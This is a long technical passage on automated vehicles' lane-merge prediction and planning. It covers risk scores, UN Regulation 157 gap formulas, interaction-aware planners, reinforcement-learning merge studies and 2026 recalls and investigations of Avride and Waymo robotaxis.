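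Li and colleagues therefore train on comparisons between moments, without any formula for the label. In a sequence that ends in a crash or near-crash, a later moment should count as riskier than an earlier one. Any moment from such a sequence should count as riskier than one from a safe sequence. And if the researchers artificially shorten a gap or raise a closing speed, the altered situation should count as riskier than the original. The network learns a score R for each moment so that the probability that a is riskier than b is

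1 / (1 + exp(R_b − R_a))

which is the logit formula again. A difference of 1 in the scores corresponds to a probability of 73%. The score therefore ranks situations without estimating the probability of a crash.

The altered situations resemble the monotonic constraints in the LightGBM study, and were not enough on their own. A network trained only on them scored 0.61 on the main test, where 1 is perfect. Training only on the order of moments within dangerous sequences gave 0.91, and training only on simulated traffic gave about 0.20.

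### Tests against real crashes

Li and colleagues tested five measures on two sets of recordings from instrumented cars. The first was the 100-Car data, which contain crashes and near-crashes. They tested their network on events from this set that they had not used to train it. The second set was crashes from SHRP2, a much larger US study whose data they had not used for training. The measures included two-dimensional time to collision, time advantage, Jiao and colleagues' measure and the emergency index, which is based on how much evasive action a driver would need to take.

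The first score in the table is the average share of safe recordings that set off no false alarm, taken over the alarm settings that catch between 90% and 100% of dangerous events. Random guessing would score 5%. The second score is the average warning time at a setting where at least 90% of alarms are right.

| Measure | Safe recordings without alarm, 100-Car | Same, SHRP2 crashes | Warning time, 100-Car | Warning time, SHRP2 crashes |
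|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional time to collision | 80.1% | 52.0% | 3.3 s | 1.8 s |
| Time advantage | 84.0% | 44.2% | 2.9 s | 0.8 s |
| Emergency index | 83.9% | 45.0% | 3.5 s | 2.1 s |
| Jiao and colleagues' measure | 82.8% | 76.5% | 3.5 s | 2.6 s |
| Li and colleagues' network | 97.1% | 85.9% | 4.3 s | 6.0 s |

The simple formulas do about as well as Jiao and colleagues' measure on the 100-Car data and much worse on the SHRP2 crashes. One reason may be that the 100-Car analysts found their events by searching the recordings for triggers such as hard braking and short times to collision before checking the video. This favours measures built from the same quantities. Crashes are a more independent test because a collision happened whatever value a formula gave.

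The 52% probably overstates how well time to collision did on the crashes. Its precision there is reported as 0% at 80% recall, which is impossible because detecting any crashes would make precision higher than 0%. Most likely, no threshold reached that recall, which would happen if the time to collision stayed infinite until shortly before many of the impacts.

Li and colleagues' network has a smaller advantage over Jiao and colleagues' measure than the warning times suggest. When both had to catch at least 90% of the SHRP2 crashes, both had a precision of about 94%. The warning time is an average over only the crashes that a measure detected, so a setting that catches a few crashes very early can score well. The safe recordings from the 100-Car study were also easy cases, since Li and colleagues excluded any with braking harder than 1.5 m/s². Harmless hard braking is common in real traffic,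 and safe moments vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so a much larger share of alarms would be false on the road.

Combining measures also helped. A weighted sum of time advantage, the emergency index and Jiao and colleagues' measure scored 96.5% on the 100-Car data, almost as high as the network's score. An engineer can inspect the sum's three weights, which makes it more attractive than the network for a safety system, but Li and colleagues report no result for it on the SHRP2 crashes.

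None of these figures is specific to merging. In 2025, Jiao and colleagues tested their measure on 110 crashes and 2,481 near-crashes and broke the results down by type (*Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*, published in a journal in 2026). Only 29 of the events were merges, while 611 involved a vehicle in an adjacent lane. If a method detected 90% of 29 events, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 96%. When several vehicles were nearby, the methods being tested voted on which one had been the danger, so a vehicle that all of them overlooked could not count against them. The researchers also left out conflicts with vehicles behind the instrumented car. For a car entering from an auxiliary lane, the vehicle behind is the lag vehicle, which Chen and colleagues had found to be the most dangerous neighbour.

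## Using the predictions to steer an automated vehicle

A merge prediction affects traffic only through the vehicle's planner, the program that chooses its path and speed. EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, list the software's tasks in a lane change: deciding whether to make it, signalling, deciding when to start, choosing the speed and carrying it out. A merge classifier helps only with deciding whether and when to change lanes, and other parts of the software can overrule it.

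### One merge from start to finish

Suppose the car in the opening example drives itself. It is doing 10 m/s with 60 metres of auxiliary lane left. The lead vehicle is 9 metres ahead at 12 m/s, and the lag vehicle is 5 metres behind at 11 m/s. Behind the lag vehicle is a 35-metre gap, then another car, also doing 11 m/s.

Once the sensors have estimated these distances and speeds, the software predicts how the lag driver will respond, usually with a learned classifier. *An Intention-Driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-Traffic Environments* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) links several programs to do this. One classifier labels the lag driver aggressive, normal or conservative from six statistics of past speed and acceleration. Another network combines that style with the current gaps and speeds into a cooperation score between 0 and 1. An LSTM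 then returns "change lane" or "keep lane". If it returns "change lane", model predictive control steers the car. This method plans the next few seconds, carries out only the first fraction of a second of the plan, and plans again. It penalizes plans that bring the car close to other vehicles.

The decisions matched those of drivers on Interstate 80 in 97.0% of test samples, compared with 69% for always answering "keep lane". On highD, without retraining, they matched in 82.3%. The researchers kept only cars in lanes 1 to 4 of Interstate 80, so they left out vehicles entering from the ramp. Training pulls the cooperation score towards 0.5 and otherwise adjusts it to predict what the lane-changing driver did, without any label for whether the lag driver yielded. A planner therefore can't treat a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance that the lag driver will make room.

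Next the planner compares gaps. Merging now would put the car 5 metres in front of a faster vehicle. Speeding up helps little, because at 2 m/s² this lag gap would take three seconds to reach 11 metres, and by then the car would be doing 16 m/s with the lead vehicle 6 metres ahead at 12 m/s. Dropping back works better. If the car brakes at 2 m/s² to 6 m/s and holds that speed, after 5.4 seconds it is 8 metres behind the lag vehicle and 22 metres ahead of the next car, and has used 36 of its 60 metres.

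A vehicle that enters the lane slowly delays everyone behind it. In the car-following model that Tang and Hu use, the time between vehicles is τ + d/v, where τ is a reaction time, d a distance and v the speed. With 1 second for τ and 7 metres for d, the time between vehicles is 1.6 seconds at 11 m/s and 2.2 seconds at 6 m/s, so slowing from 11 to 6 m/s would cut the lane's flow from about 2,200 vehicles an hour to 1,660 until speeds recovered.

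Tang and Hu choose the merging point and speed by working backwards from the end of the lane, which suits the problem because the penalty for failing to merge is known there. In an invented example, stopping at the end has a penalty of 10, a mediocre gap that stays available has a penalty of 4, and each second brings a 30% chance of a good gap with a penalty of 1. With one second left, the expected penalty for waiting is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.3, so the planner should take the mediocre gap. With two seconds left, it is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1, so the planner should wait. Like human drivers, this planner accepts worse gaps near the end of the ramp, so it too needs a minimum-gap rule that doesn't depend on how much lane is left.

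One such rule is in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that drive a car on motorways at up to 130 km/h without continuous input from the driver. A lane change must not force an approaching vehicle to brake harder than A, starting B seconds after the manoeuvre begins, in order to stay at least as far away as the merging vehicle travels in C seconds. If v is the merging vehicle's speed and Δv is how much faster the lag vehicle is, this gives

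minimum lag gap = Δv·B + Δv²/(2A) + v·C

with A = 3.0 m/s², B = 0.4 seconds and C = 1 second. For the gap behind the lag vehicle, where the next car is 5 m/s faster, the minimum is 2 + 4.2 + 6 = 12.2 metres. The car has 22, so the gap passes. For the gap it started beside, the minimum is 0.4 + 0.2 + 10 = 10.6 metres and the car has 5, so the rule forbids a merge that the US-101 tree recommended.

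Under the regulation, the lane change procedure starts with the indicator, and the car then moves towards the lane marking. The manoeuvre itself starts when a front tyre crosses the marking, and the space must be expected to stay free throughout. At a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s², the regulation's target maximum, a move of 3.6 metres takes at least 3.8 seconds. For a car 1.8 metres wide, about 2.5 of those seconds come after the tyre reaches the marking. At that point, the car in the example has 24 metres of lane left and needs 15 of them to finish.

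If the car behind speeds up, the planner can abort the merge, which the regulation allows if traffic lets the automated vehicle steer back into its old lane. If the vehicle turns back one second after crossing and takes another 1.5 seconds to return, it has about 9 metres of that lane left and can stop by braking at 2.1 m/s². If it turns back a second later, it has under 3 metres left and must brake at about 7 m/s². The planner therefore needs a cutoff after which it finishes the merge unless doing so would cause a collision.

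Stopping at the end of the lane prevents an immediate crash but makes the next merge attempt harder. For a stationary car beside traffic doing 11 m/s, the formula gives a minimum lag gap of 24.6 metres, more than twice the 10.6 metres needed by a car moving at 10 m/s.

### Rules compared with drivers

B is 0.4 seconds only if the car's sensors have detected the full width of the lag vehicle for at least a second while the car was drifting. Otherwise B is 1.4 seconds, which increases the minimum gap by the distance the lag vehicle closes in one second. The rule allows a smaller gap after a visible drift because the drift gives the lag driver time to notice that the car is about to change lanes.

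Under Regulation 157, a car making a non-urgent lane change should aim not to make the lag driver brake at all. In a minimum risk manoeuvre, the system brings the car to a safe stop because the driver hasn't taken over or something has failed. A then rises to 3.7 m/s² and B can fall to zero. In the opening example, this reduces the minimum distance only from 10.6 to 10.1 metres, because almost all of it comes from the one-second term.

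UN Regulation No. 79, on steering equipment, uses the same three values as its standard case for lane changes that the driver commands. Regulation No. 171 covers more capable assistance systems, whose drivers remain responsible for the vehicle and must watch the traffic and the system at all times. Under both regulations, the driver can overrule the software. Under Regulation No. 157 the system drives, although the driver can take over at any time.

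Another well-known rule, responsibility-sensitive safety, comes from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, who published it in 2017. It requires a rear vehicle to be able to stop even if the vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can:

minimum distance = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

The speeds of the rear and front vehicles are v_r and v_f, and ρ is the rear driver's reaction time. During that time the rear vehicle may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front vehicle brakes at up to b_max. A car that cuts in has to leave the lag driver this distance. With a reaction time of 1 second, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s², the distance in the opening example is 11 + 1 + 21.1 − 6.3 = 26.9 metres. If the lag driver doesn't accelerate and both vehicles brake at 7 m/s², it is 12.5 metres.

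| Source of the limit | Smallest lag gap in the opening example |
|---|---|
| Decision tree trained on US-101 drivers | 2.4 m |
| UN Regulation 157, lag vehicle detected for a second during the drift | 10.6 m |
| MOBIL's safety criterion | 11.1 m |
| UN Regulation 157, otherwise | 11.6 m |
| Responsibility-sensitive safety, equal braking | 12.5 m |
| Responsibility-sensitive safety, cautious values | 26.9 m |

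The tree's threshold is the lower edge of a group of situations in which most drivers merged, not the typical gap. It shows that in congestion many drivers on US-101 accepted lag gaps that every rule in the table would forbid. They avoided collisions because the lag driver usually made room and the merging car seldom braked hard. Regulation 157 also relies on the merging car not braking hard, because its formula assumes that the car keeps its speed. If the car entered with 10.6 metres behind it and then braked at 8 m/s², a lag driver who took a second to react and braked equally hard would hit it.

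At higher speeds, the rule is closer to what drivers do. It requires a gap of 40 metres when a car enters at 90 km/h in front of one doing 120 km/h, and the average gaps at lane changes in highD were 55 to 84 metres.

Regulation 157 also covers lag vehicles that the sensors cannot detect, which some predictors treat as empty space. A system that detects no approaching vehicle must assume there is one just beyond the range of its rear sensors, travelling at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. A car entering at 60 km/h where the limit is 130 km/h therefore needs to detect vehicles 156 metres behind it. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) records a later supplement that limits regular lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle an approaching vehicle's speed.

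### Never merging and forcing a merge

A car that follows such a rule may not find a gap in dense traffic. Regulation 157 sets a minimum following distance of 13.6 metres at 36 km/h. If the car in the opening example needed that distance ahead of it as it entered, plus 10.6 metres behind and 5 metres for its own length, the lead and lag vehicles would have to be 29 metres apart. In a lane carrying 1,800 vehicles an hour at 11 m/s, the average space is 17 metres. If vehicles arrived at random, as Tang and Hu assume, about one space in five would be long enough, and real congestion has fewer such spaces.

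Human drivers can merge because others make room for them. A planner that predicts the other vehicles' paths and then looks for a free path between them ignores this. If no driver would leave a 29-metre gap unprompted, it predicts that every gap will stay closed, and the car waits until its lane ends. Roboticists call this the frozen robot problem. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, trace it to planners that ignore the vehicle's own influence on other drivers.

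Predicting what the lag driver will do if the car starts to move over is the apparent remedy, but it can lead to the opposite failure. As Mustafa and colleagues point out, such a planner acts as a leader to whom everyone else responds, so it may force its way in on the assumption that other drivers will avoid every collision.

Training on recordings can make this bias worse. Suppose that, of 100 lag drivers, 40 would make room anyway, 20 would do so only if the merging car started to move over, and 40 never would. People look for signs of cooperation before they move, so they might move over in front of 36 drivers from the first group, 10 from the second and 4 from the third. The lag driver makes room in 46 of those 50 recordings, or 92%. But if an automated car moved over in front of all 100, only 60 would make room. In the merging game described earlier, merging was worthwhile only if the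 chance of yielding exceeded 77%, so a car that relied on the 92% figure would merge when it should not.

A classifier's score on recorded merges can't reveal this error, since the recorded drivers had chosen when to move. It takes a closed-loop test.

### On-ramp tests with reacting traffic

Mustafa and colleagues tried to avoid both failures with a planner that tests the lag driver's reaction before committing. Several times during a merge, it repeats these steps:

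1. It makes many variations of its current plan by adding random changes to the steering and acceleration.
2. It groups similar plans. For each group, a learned traffic model called SMART generates several possible futures, step by step, in which the surrounding vehicles react to the plan.
3. It estimates the probability of a collision from these futures and gives each plan a cost for risk, for speed and for straying from its intended path.
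4. It averages the plans with weights that shrink exponentially as the cost rises, carries out the first step and starts again.

With costs of 10, 12 and 20 and the paper's scaling parameter set to 2, the weights in the last step would be 73%, 27% and 0.5%.

The car needs no separate instruction to test the other driver. If it edges towards the target lane, the lag driver is likely to respond clearly, either by braking or by carrying on. The simulated futures then agree with one another, and the estimated risk is lower than when half show the driver braking and half show the driver carrying on. Regulation 157 is compatible with this behaviour, because it allows the car to signal and move towards the lane marking when a gap is "expected to become available shortly".

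The tests took place in nuPlan, a driving simulator, with other drivers ranging from cooperative to uncooperative. All five planners had the same traffic model and differed only in how they used its predictions. Each attempted an on-ramp merge 20 times.

| How the planner predicts the other drivers | Runs with a collision | Average time to merge |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of its own plan | 2 of 20 | 11.5 s |
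| Given only its previous plan | 5 of 20 | 7.8 s |
| Given each new plan, most likely reaction only | 4 of 20 | 7.5 s |
| Given each new plan, but with fixed probabilities | 3 of 20 | 9.1 s |
| Full method | 0 of 20 | 8.3 s |

The planner that ignored its own influence was the slowest and still collided twice, so excessive caution didn't make it safe. The planners that expected a reaction but left out part of the uncertainty merged sooner and crashed more, which is consistent with overconfidence.

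With only twenty runs, a planner with a true collision rate of 14% would have about a 5% chance of finishing them all without a crash. The difference between no collisions and two could easily be due to chance, and even a difference between none and five would arise by chance about one time in twenty. Speeds averaged about 2.5 m/s, so the results apply to traffic moving at little more than walking pace.

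In a second scenario, a merge into an occupied adjacent lane, the full method succeeded in 75% of attempts and the others in 37.5% to 62.5%. The paper reports 20 runs for this scenario too, but 37.5% of 20 is 7.5 merges. With 16 runs, the percentages would give whole numbers of merges.

### Responding to someone else's merge

A planner also has to respond to other people's merges. Manzour and colleagues connected their knowledge-graph predictor to a car in CARLA, another driving simulator. In the October 2026 study, a vehicle stuck behind a slower one moves into the automated car's lane, leaving little room. In two of the three designs, the planner treats that vehicle as being in its new lane as soon as the predictor predicts the change. It then scores each lane by adding up 1/(time to collision) for the vehicles the automated car is closing on. Two vehicles with times of 4 and 10 seconds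 give a score of 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35. The planner picks the available lane with the lowest score.

The researchers ran each design three times and reported figures from one representative run.

| | Reacts once the vehicle is in its lane | Brakes after the prediction | Changes lane after the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Yes | No | No |
| Start of response, before the time of the collision | 0.97 s | about 3.5 s | about 3.5 s |
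| Hardest braking before that time | 6.4 m/s² | 4.4 m/s² | 0.6 m/s² |
| Smallest time to collision | 0.015 s | 3.9 s | 1.3 s |

The prediction gave the car an extra 2.5 seconds, which was enough to avoid the crash. But the comparison favours prediction, because the reactive car ignored the merging vehicle until it had entered the lane, whereas an attentive driver would respond to its drift towards the lane. The car that changed lane also had a third lane to use, which the other two cars did not.

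Regulation 157 already requires more than the reactive design. A system must avoid a collision with a slower vehicle that cuts in at constant speed if its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the time to collision, when its tyre is 0.3 metres over the marking, exceeds

(closing speed)/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The formula gives 0.77 seconds at a closing speed of 5 m/s. It corresponds to a system that reacts in 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s².

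Every run contained a real lane change, so the study doesn't show the effects of a wrong prediction. The car that braked early reached 4.4 m/s², which is harder than the braking Regulation 157 allows a merging car to impose on others. The car-following formula probably caused this, because it treats the predicted vehicle as already in the lane at a short distance and overreacts to close cut-ins. On a motorway where only 60% of a good classifier's alarms are right, two in five of these braking manoeuvres would be for a vehicle that didn't merge. A planner could brake gently when the prediction appears and harder once the vehicle's drift confirms it.

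### Learning to merge by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act and rewarding good results, so it needs no recordings of human drivers. In *Z-Merge*, Ibork, Won and Das (2026) trained automated cars this way on a simulated on-ramp with a 100-metre merging zone. Ten times a second, each car chooses to change lane, accelerate or brake, set a distance to the vehicle ahead, or carry on. A roadside unit sends it the average speed, density and queues in each zone of the road. The researchers compared this method with others that only change lanes, only adjust gaps, or do both without the zone information, and they varied the share of automated cars in the traffic.

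| Method | Collisions, 5% automated | Successful merges, 5% automated | Collisions, 60% automated | Successful merges, 60% automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Merge | 6.3% | 16.5% | 2.7% | 93.3% |
| Lane changes only | 11.3% | 7.9% | 2.1% | 89.5% |
| Gap adjustment only | 0% | 16.4% | 0.07% | 59.4% |
| Both, without zone information | 6.3% | 17.5% | 6.2% | 82.6% |

The collision figures are shares of the automated cars. A merge is successful if the ramp vehicle enters without a collision or a stop. Cars using the gap-adjustment method hardly ever crashed, but even with 60% automated cars about two in five ramp vehicles failed to merge. The method would rank best in a safety table that left out the success rate. With Z-Merge, most of the ramp vehicles got onto the motorway, but about one automated car in 38 crashed, which would be unacceptable on a real road. The study's text gives the last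 method a collision rate of 21.2% with 5% automated cars, but its table gives 6.3%.

The rewards may explain some of the crashes. As printed, the penalty for a collision is 1 point, while the penalty for being within 12 metres of a neighbour in the target lane is 12 divided by the distance, or 2 points at 6 metres. The program compresses both with the same function before weighting them, so a collision is still penalised less than a near miss. Another penalty rises from almost nothing at the start of the merging lane to 1 at its end, so cars learn not to get stuck there. Under these rewards, merging even at the risk of a collision could be a sensible policy, and a planner that learned it would need an outside rule to prevent unsafe merges.

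### What a simulated merge can't settle

The results of all three studies depend on how the simulated drivers behave. Mustafa and colleagues avoided the easy mistake of giving the planner and the simulator the same driver model. Their planner learned from recorded traffic, while the simulated drivers followed a version of the Intelligent Driver Model. But the collision rates still depend on how many uncooperative drivers they included, because even a reckless planner would have passed if every driver had yielded.

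Ibork and colleagues used a flow of 3,600 vehicles an hour in each main lane, or one every second, which is well above what a real motorway lane carries. Their automated cars also exchanged data by radio with surrounding vehicles, which most cars on the road today can't do. None of the three studies reports a test in which a lorry hid the lag vehicle or the measured positions contained errors, though both would affect the planner's estimate of the gap.

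More runs would solve only part of the problem. To support a claim that fewer than one merge in a million ends in a crash, a designer needs about three million simulated merges without a crash. Even then, the claim would depend on how accurately the simulation represents rare events, such as a lag driver looking at a phone. Simulation is much better at finding faults, since a planner that collides in 5 of 20 staged merges needs fixing regardless of the mix of drivers on real roads.

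### The 2026 UN regulation

Until 2026, UN rules dealt with particular systems such as motorway lane keeping. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June of that year. The new UN regulation, provisionally No. 185, was not yet in force in early December. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object within six months, so it cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. A parallel technical regulation, No. 26, is for countries with other approval systems. China is basing its national rules on its draft and adding more detail.

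The new regulation takes a different approach from Regulation 157. UN session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe drafts that rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe) and monitoring of vehicles in use. A manufacturer would therefore probably have to choose its own limit for the lag gap and defend it. The formula in Regulation 157 is an obvious starting point, but its one-second term would keep many cars waiting in congestion. A looser limit would need evidence that lag drivers make room for automated cars.

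Guidance for applying the new rules was on the agenda of the forum's November session (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). It covers normal driving, critical situations and failures. Under a proposal recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a vehicle that has to abandon its trip should end fully stopped with the parking brake on, though how it gets there may vary with the situation. At the end of an auxiliary lane, a planner would have to weigh such a stop against the danger of restarting beside fast traffic.

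Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the January draft uses a competent and careful human driver as the benchmark for performance. Recordings such as NGSIM include whoever happened to be on the road, so a manufacturer that trains on them would have to show which of the merges a careful driver would have made.

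## What investigations, recalls and crash data show on the road

US regulators learn how automated vehicles change lanes mainly from crash reports and recalls. Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes while an automated driving system is in use. In a recall, a company reports a safety defect and how it will fix it. For a robotaxi fleet, the fix is usually a software update that the company installs on its own cars. Companies describe what their vehicles did but rarely disclose which part of the software went wrong, so linking a crash to a merge prediction takes some reconstruction.

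### Avride's lane changes

Avride fits its automated driving system to ordinary cars such as the Hyundai Ioniq 5, and some of them have carried Uber passengers in Dallas since December 2025. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. In every crash, the automated system was driving while an operator supervised from behind the wheel.

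NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the summary that opened the investigation, describes videos of cars that changed lanes into the path of a vehicle close beside them, or into the vehicle itself. Other cars failed to slow for vehicles entering their lane, or hit stationary objects that partly blocked it. An automated car that moves into an occupied space has made a false merge, while one that does not slow for a vehicle entering its lane may have missed another driver's merge. NHTSA suspects "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence", but does not give the number of crashes for each behaviour.

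The 16 crashes resulted only from errors that the operators failed to catch. Avride also reviewed its records of near misses and operator takeovers, which would show how often the software made the same errors without a crash, but its recall report contains no figures from them.

Avride replied that its incidents per mile driven had steadily fallen, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. That may well be true, since a growing fleet can have more crashes but a lower crash rate. Checking it would require the monthly mileage, and even if the overall incident rate fell, the rate of lane-change incidents could have stayed constant.

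In August 2026 Avride recalled 223 systems. In its defect report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), it acknowledges that the software could begin a merge or veer into the next lane without yielding to a vehicle there or keeping a safe distance from it.

### The time left to the operator

Avride also concedes that this could happen "with limited warning", which left the operator much less time to take over, and that the warning could be too short whether or not the indicator was on. The company does not give the warning time in seconds.

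A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane is 1.7 metres from a 2-metre-wide pickup in the middle of the next lane. If the car accelerates sideways at 1 m/s², the target maximum in UN Regulation 157, the two touch after 1.8 seconds. An operator who steers back after 1 second has 1.2 metres left and can stop the sideways movement with a gentle deceleration of about 0.4 m/s². After 1.5 seconds, less than 0.6 metres is left and the operator needs about 2 m/s². Avride's description of the defect also includes abrupt steering in response to a developing conflict. At 2 m/s² sideways, the vehicles touch after 1.3 seconds, so an operator who takes a second to react has almost no chance of preventing contact.

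The operator also has to notice that something is wrong. A lane change into an occupied space starts with the same indicator and slow drift as a correct one, so the operator can't tell them apart by the car's movement until it is nearly too late. The only reliable way to supervise is to check the gap independently before every lane change, and few people could keep that up for a whole shift when the software is usually right.

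### Two crashes reconstructed

A crash in Austin in April 2026 happened during a mandatory lane change. According to Avride's account in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, an Avride Ioniq 5 in the right lane came up to a stationary work truck blocking its way. The Ioniq signalled and moved left, and its left side hit the right side of a pickup driving straight ahead in the left lane. Its reported speed was 11 mph, or about 5 m/s.

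What the error was depends on how fast the pickup was going. If it was also doing 5 m/s, it was alongside the whole time, and the car moved into a space with no lag gap. Every limit discussed in the previous section would have ruled that out, including the 2.4 metres of the US-101 decision tree. If the pickup was doing 15 m/s, it was gaining 10 metres every second and could have been up to 18 metres behind when the car began to drift. The decision tree could have recommended that merge, because it makes little use of the lag vehicle's speed, whereas the formula in Regulation 157 would have required almost 26 metres.

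The car could have refused the gap with little downside. At 5 m/s, it could have stopped in about 4 metres with moderate braking and waited behind the truck until the left lane was clear. The choice is much harder for a car at the end of a motorway ramp, so the system failed at one of the easier versions of the task.

In a second account reproduced by Platform Aeronaut, an Avride car in Dallas in May 2026 was merging from the right lane into the middle lane when a car from the left lane began to enter the same space without signalling. The Avride car stopped to avoid it. The report records a collision with property damage and lists the Avride car's speed as 0 mph.

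Merge classifiers are badly suited to this situation. The five inputs that Edara and colleagues used describe the lead and lag vehicles in the target lane, and the other car was in neither position until it moved over. To foresee that move, a system would have to predict the driver's intention from two lanes away, without an indicator. Stopping may have prevented one collision, but a car that stops partway through a merge also obstructs the traffic behind it.

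### Whether the update worked

Avride says it fixed the defect with three updates released between 5 January and 26 March 2026, and that the last had reached every car by 27 April. The updates limit the car's sideways manoeuvres and the lanes it may enter, and prevent a lane change when the software detects a possible conflict. These are rule checks separate from the prediction, like the minimum gap in Regulation 157.

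The Austin crash happened in April, but the published report omits the day. If the car already had the March update, it made a conflicting lane change that the updated system was supposed to block. Otherwise, the crash is another example of the old defect. Avride could settle this by disclosing which version the car was running.

The official documents also differ on which software was defective. Avride's recall covers all versions before a release of 14 July 2026. The regulator's letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026), mentions only versions before the first January update. If the letter is right, a car that crashed in April had probably received the remedy months earlier.

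The July release adds a collision warning for the operator, which Avride describes as extra protection in case the behaviour returns. The release had reached 60% of the fleet by 8 August. The warning is useful only if it comes before the drift, because a warning half a second into the swerve described above would leave the operator 0.8 seconds, less than the one second needed to react.

### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

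Avride's cars made lane changes that they should not have made. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has instead had trouble with cars failing to leave or stay out of lanes closed by roadworks. It recalled its vehicles twice in 2026 because some had driven into closed freeway lanes or construction zones.

| Date in 2026 | Entries | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix |
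| 19 April | 5 | The same, also in Phoenix |
| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Entered closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Entered closed freeway lanes |

The first three rows come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) on Waymo's June recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles, all capable of driverless freeway travel. The other two come from press reports of the November recall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) takes its figures from the recall documents and gives a total of 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) gives the same total and also counts 11 entries. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions another report that put the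 November total at 3,871, which is the same as the June figure and was probably copied from it.

Not every entry was a missed mandatory lane change in the strict sense. In Phoenix the cars should have taken another route instead of the closed ramp. In the Bay Area they wrongly moved between the cones from an open lane into the closed lane beside it. They then had to change back into the open lanes, and failed to do so promptly. Waymo says the software either did not recognise the construction zone or was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards".

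A passenger's account fits the second explanation. According to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Elliot Slade was riding from San Mateo to San Francisco in May when the car sped through a construction zone and police chased it. Slade told reporters that the trouble started near a merge, where "the lanes were kind of all merging" (The Washington Times, 2026). A planner that gives too much weight to avoiding nearby vehicles would tend to move into an empty lane when traffic is merging from the other side.

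### An empty lane looks like a perfect gap

A merge classifier would make the same mistake. A closed lane usually has no traffic, so its lead and lag gaps are as long as the sensors can measure. The US-101 tree would recommend entering it, because none of its five inputs records whether the lane is open. The LightGBM model for German motorways is explicitly constrained so that the probability of a lane change rises with the room in the neighbouring lane. Both models were trained on recordings in which every lane was open, so they could not learn to avoid closed ones.

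Models trained at work zones, such as the Singapore tree, would do better, but only because the researchers already knew which lane was closed. An automated car has to find this out early. At 65 mph (29 m/s), a lane change that takes 3.8 seconds covers 110 metres. If the car also needs 10 seconds to find a gap, it has to recognise the closure about 400 metres before the lane ends. Cones are hard to make out at that distance, especially behind a lorry, so signs and advance information from road authorities matter a great deal.

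Waymo's June remedy addressed both problems. The update helped the cars recognize construction zones, gave those zones more weight against other hazards, and made a car slow down when it might be in one. The company also improved its information about planned closures and made its remote staff better able to help a car that had entered one. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June and had updated all affected cars by 29 June.

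The entries returned in the autumn. Waymo's cars made 13 recorded entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The update did not prevent further entries, but these counts don't measure whether it helped, because the fleet was larger in the autumn and the freeway mileage in each period is missing.

The entries were also clustered, with 15 of the 24 happening on three days. Cars running the same software are likely to repeat the same error at a badly marked closure, whereas human drivers each judge it separately and most will get it right. The 24 entries may therefore represent only a handful of different closures, which is a small sample for deciding what the software can handle. But a single well-chosen test could have exposed a fault shared by a whole group of cars.

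### The freeway ban

On 9 November, three Waymo cars entered a closure, apparently the one on Highway 101 near Burlingame that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cites. The next day, according to Rivers, another Waymo car tried to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the hard shoulder. An automated car must exclude both closed lanes and shoulders when it looks for a gap, even though they are empty.

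*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the California DMV barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways from 11 November and announced the ban on 17 November. The DMV cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, which continued despite earlier corrective measures. The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026).

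Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere, including in states that had not asked it to. It had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Stopping is the safest available response for an operator that cannot yet recognise closures reliably, but it does not solve the problem of recognising them.

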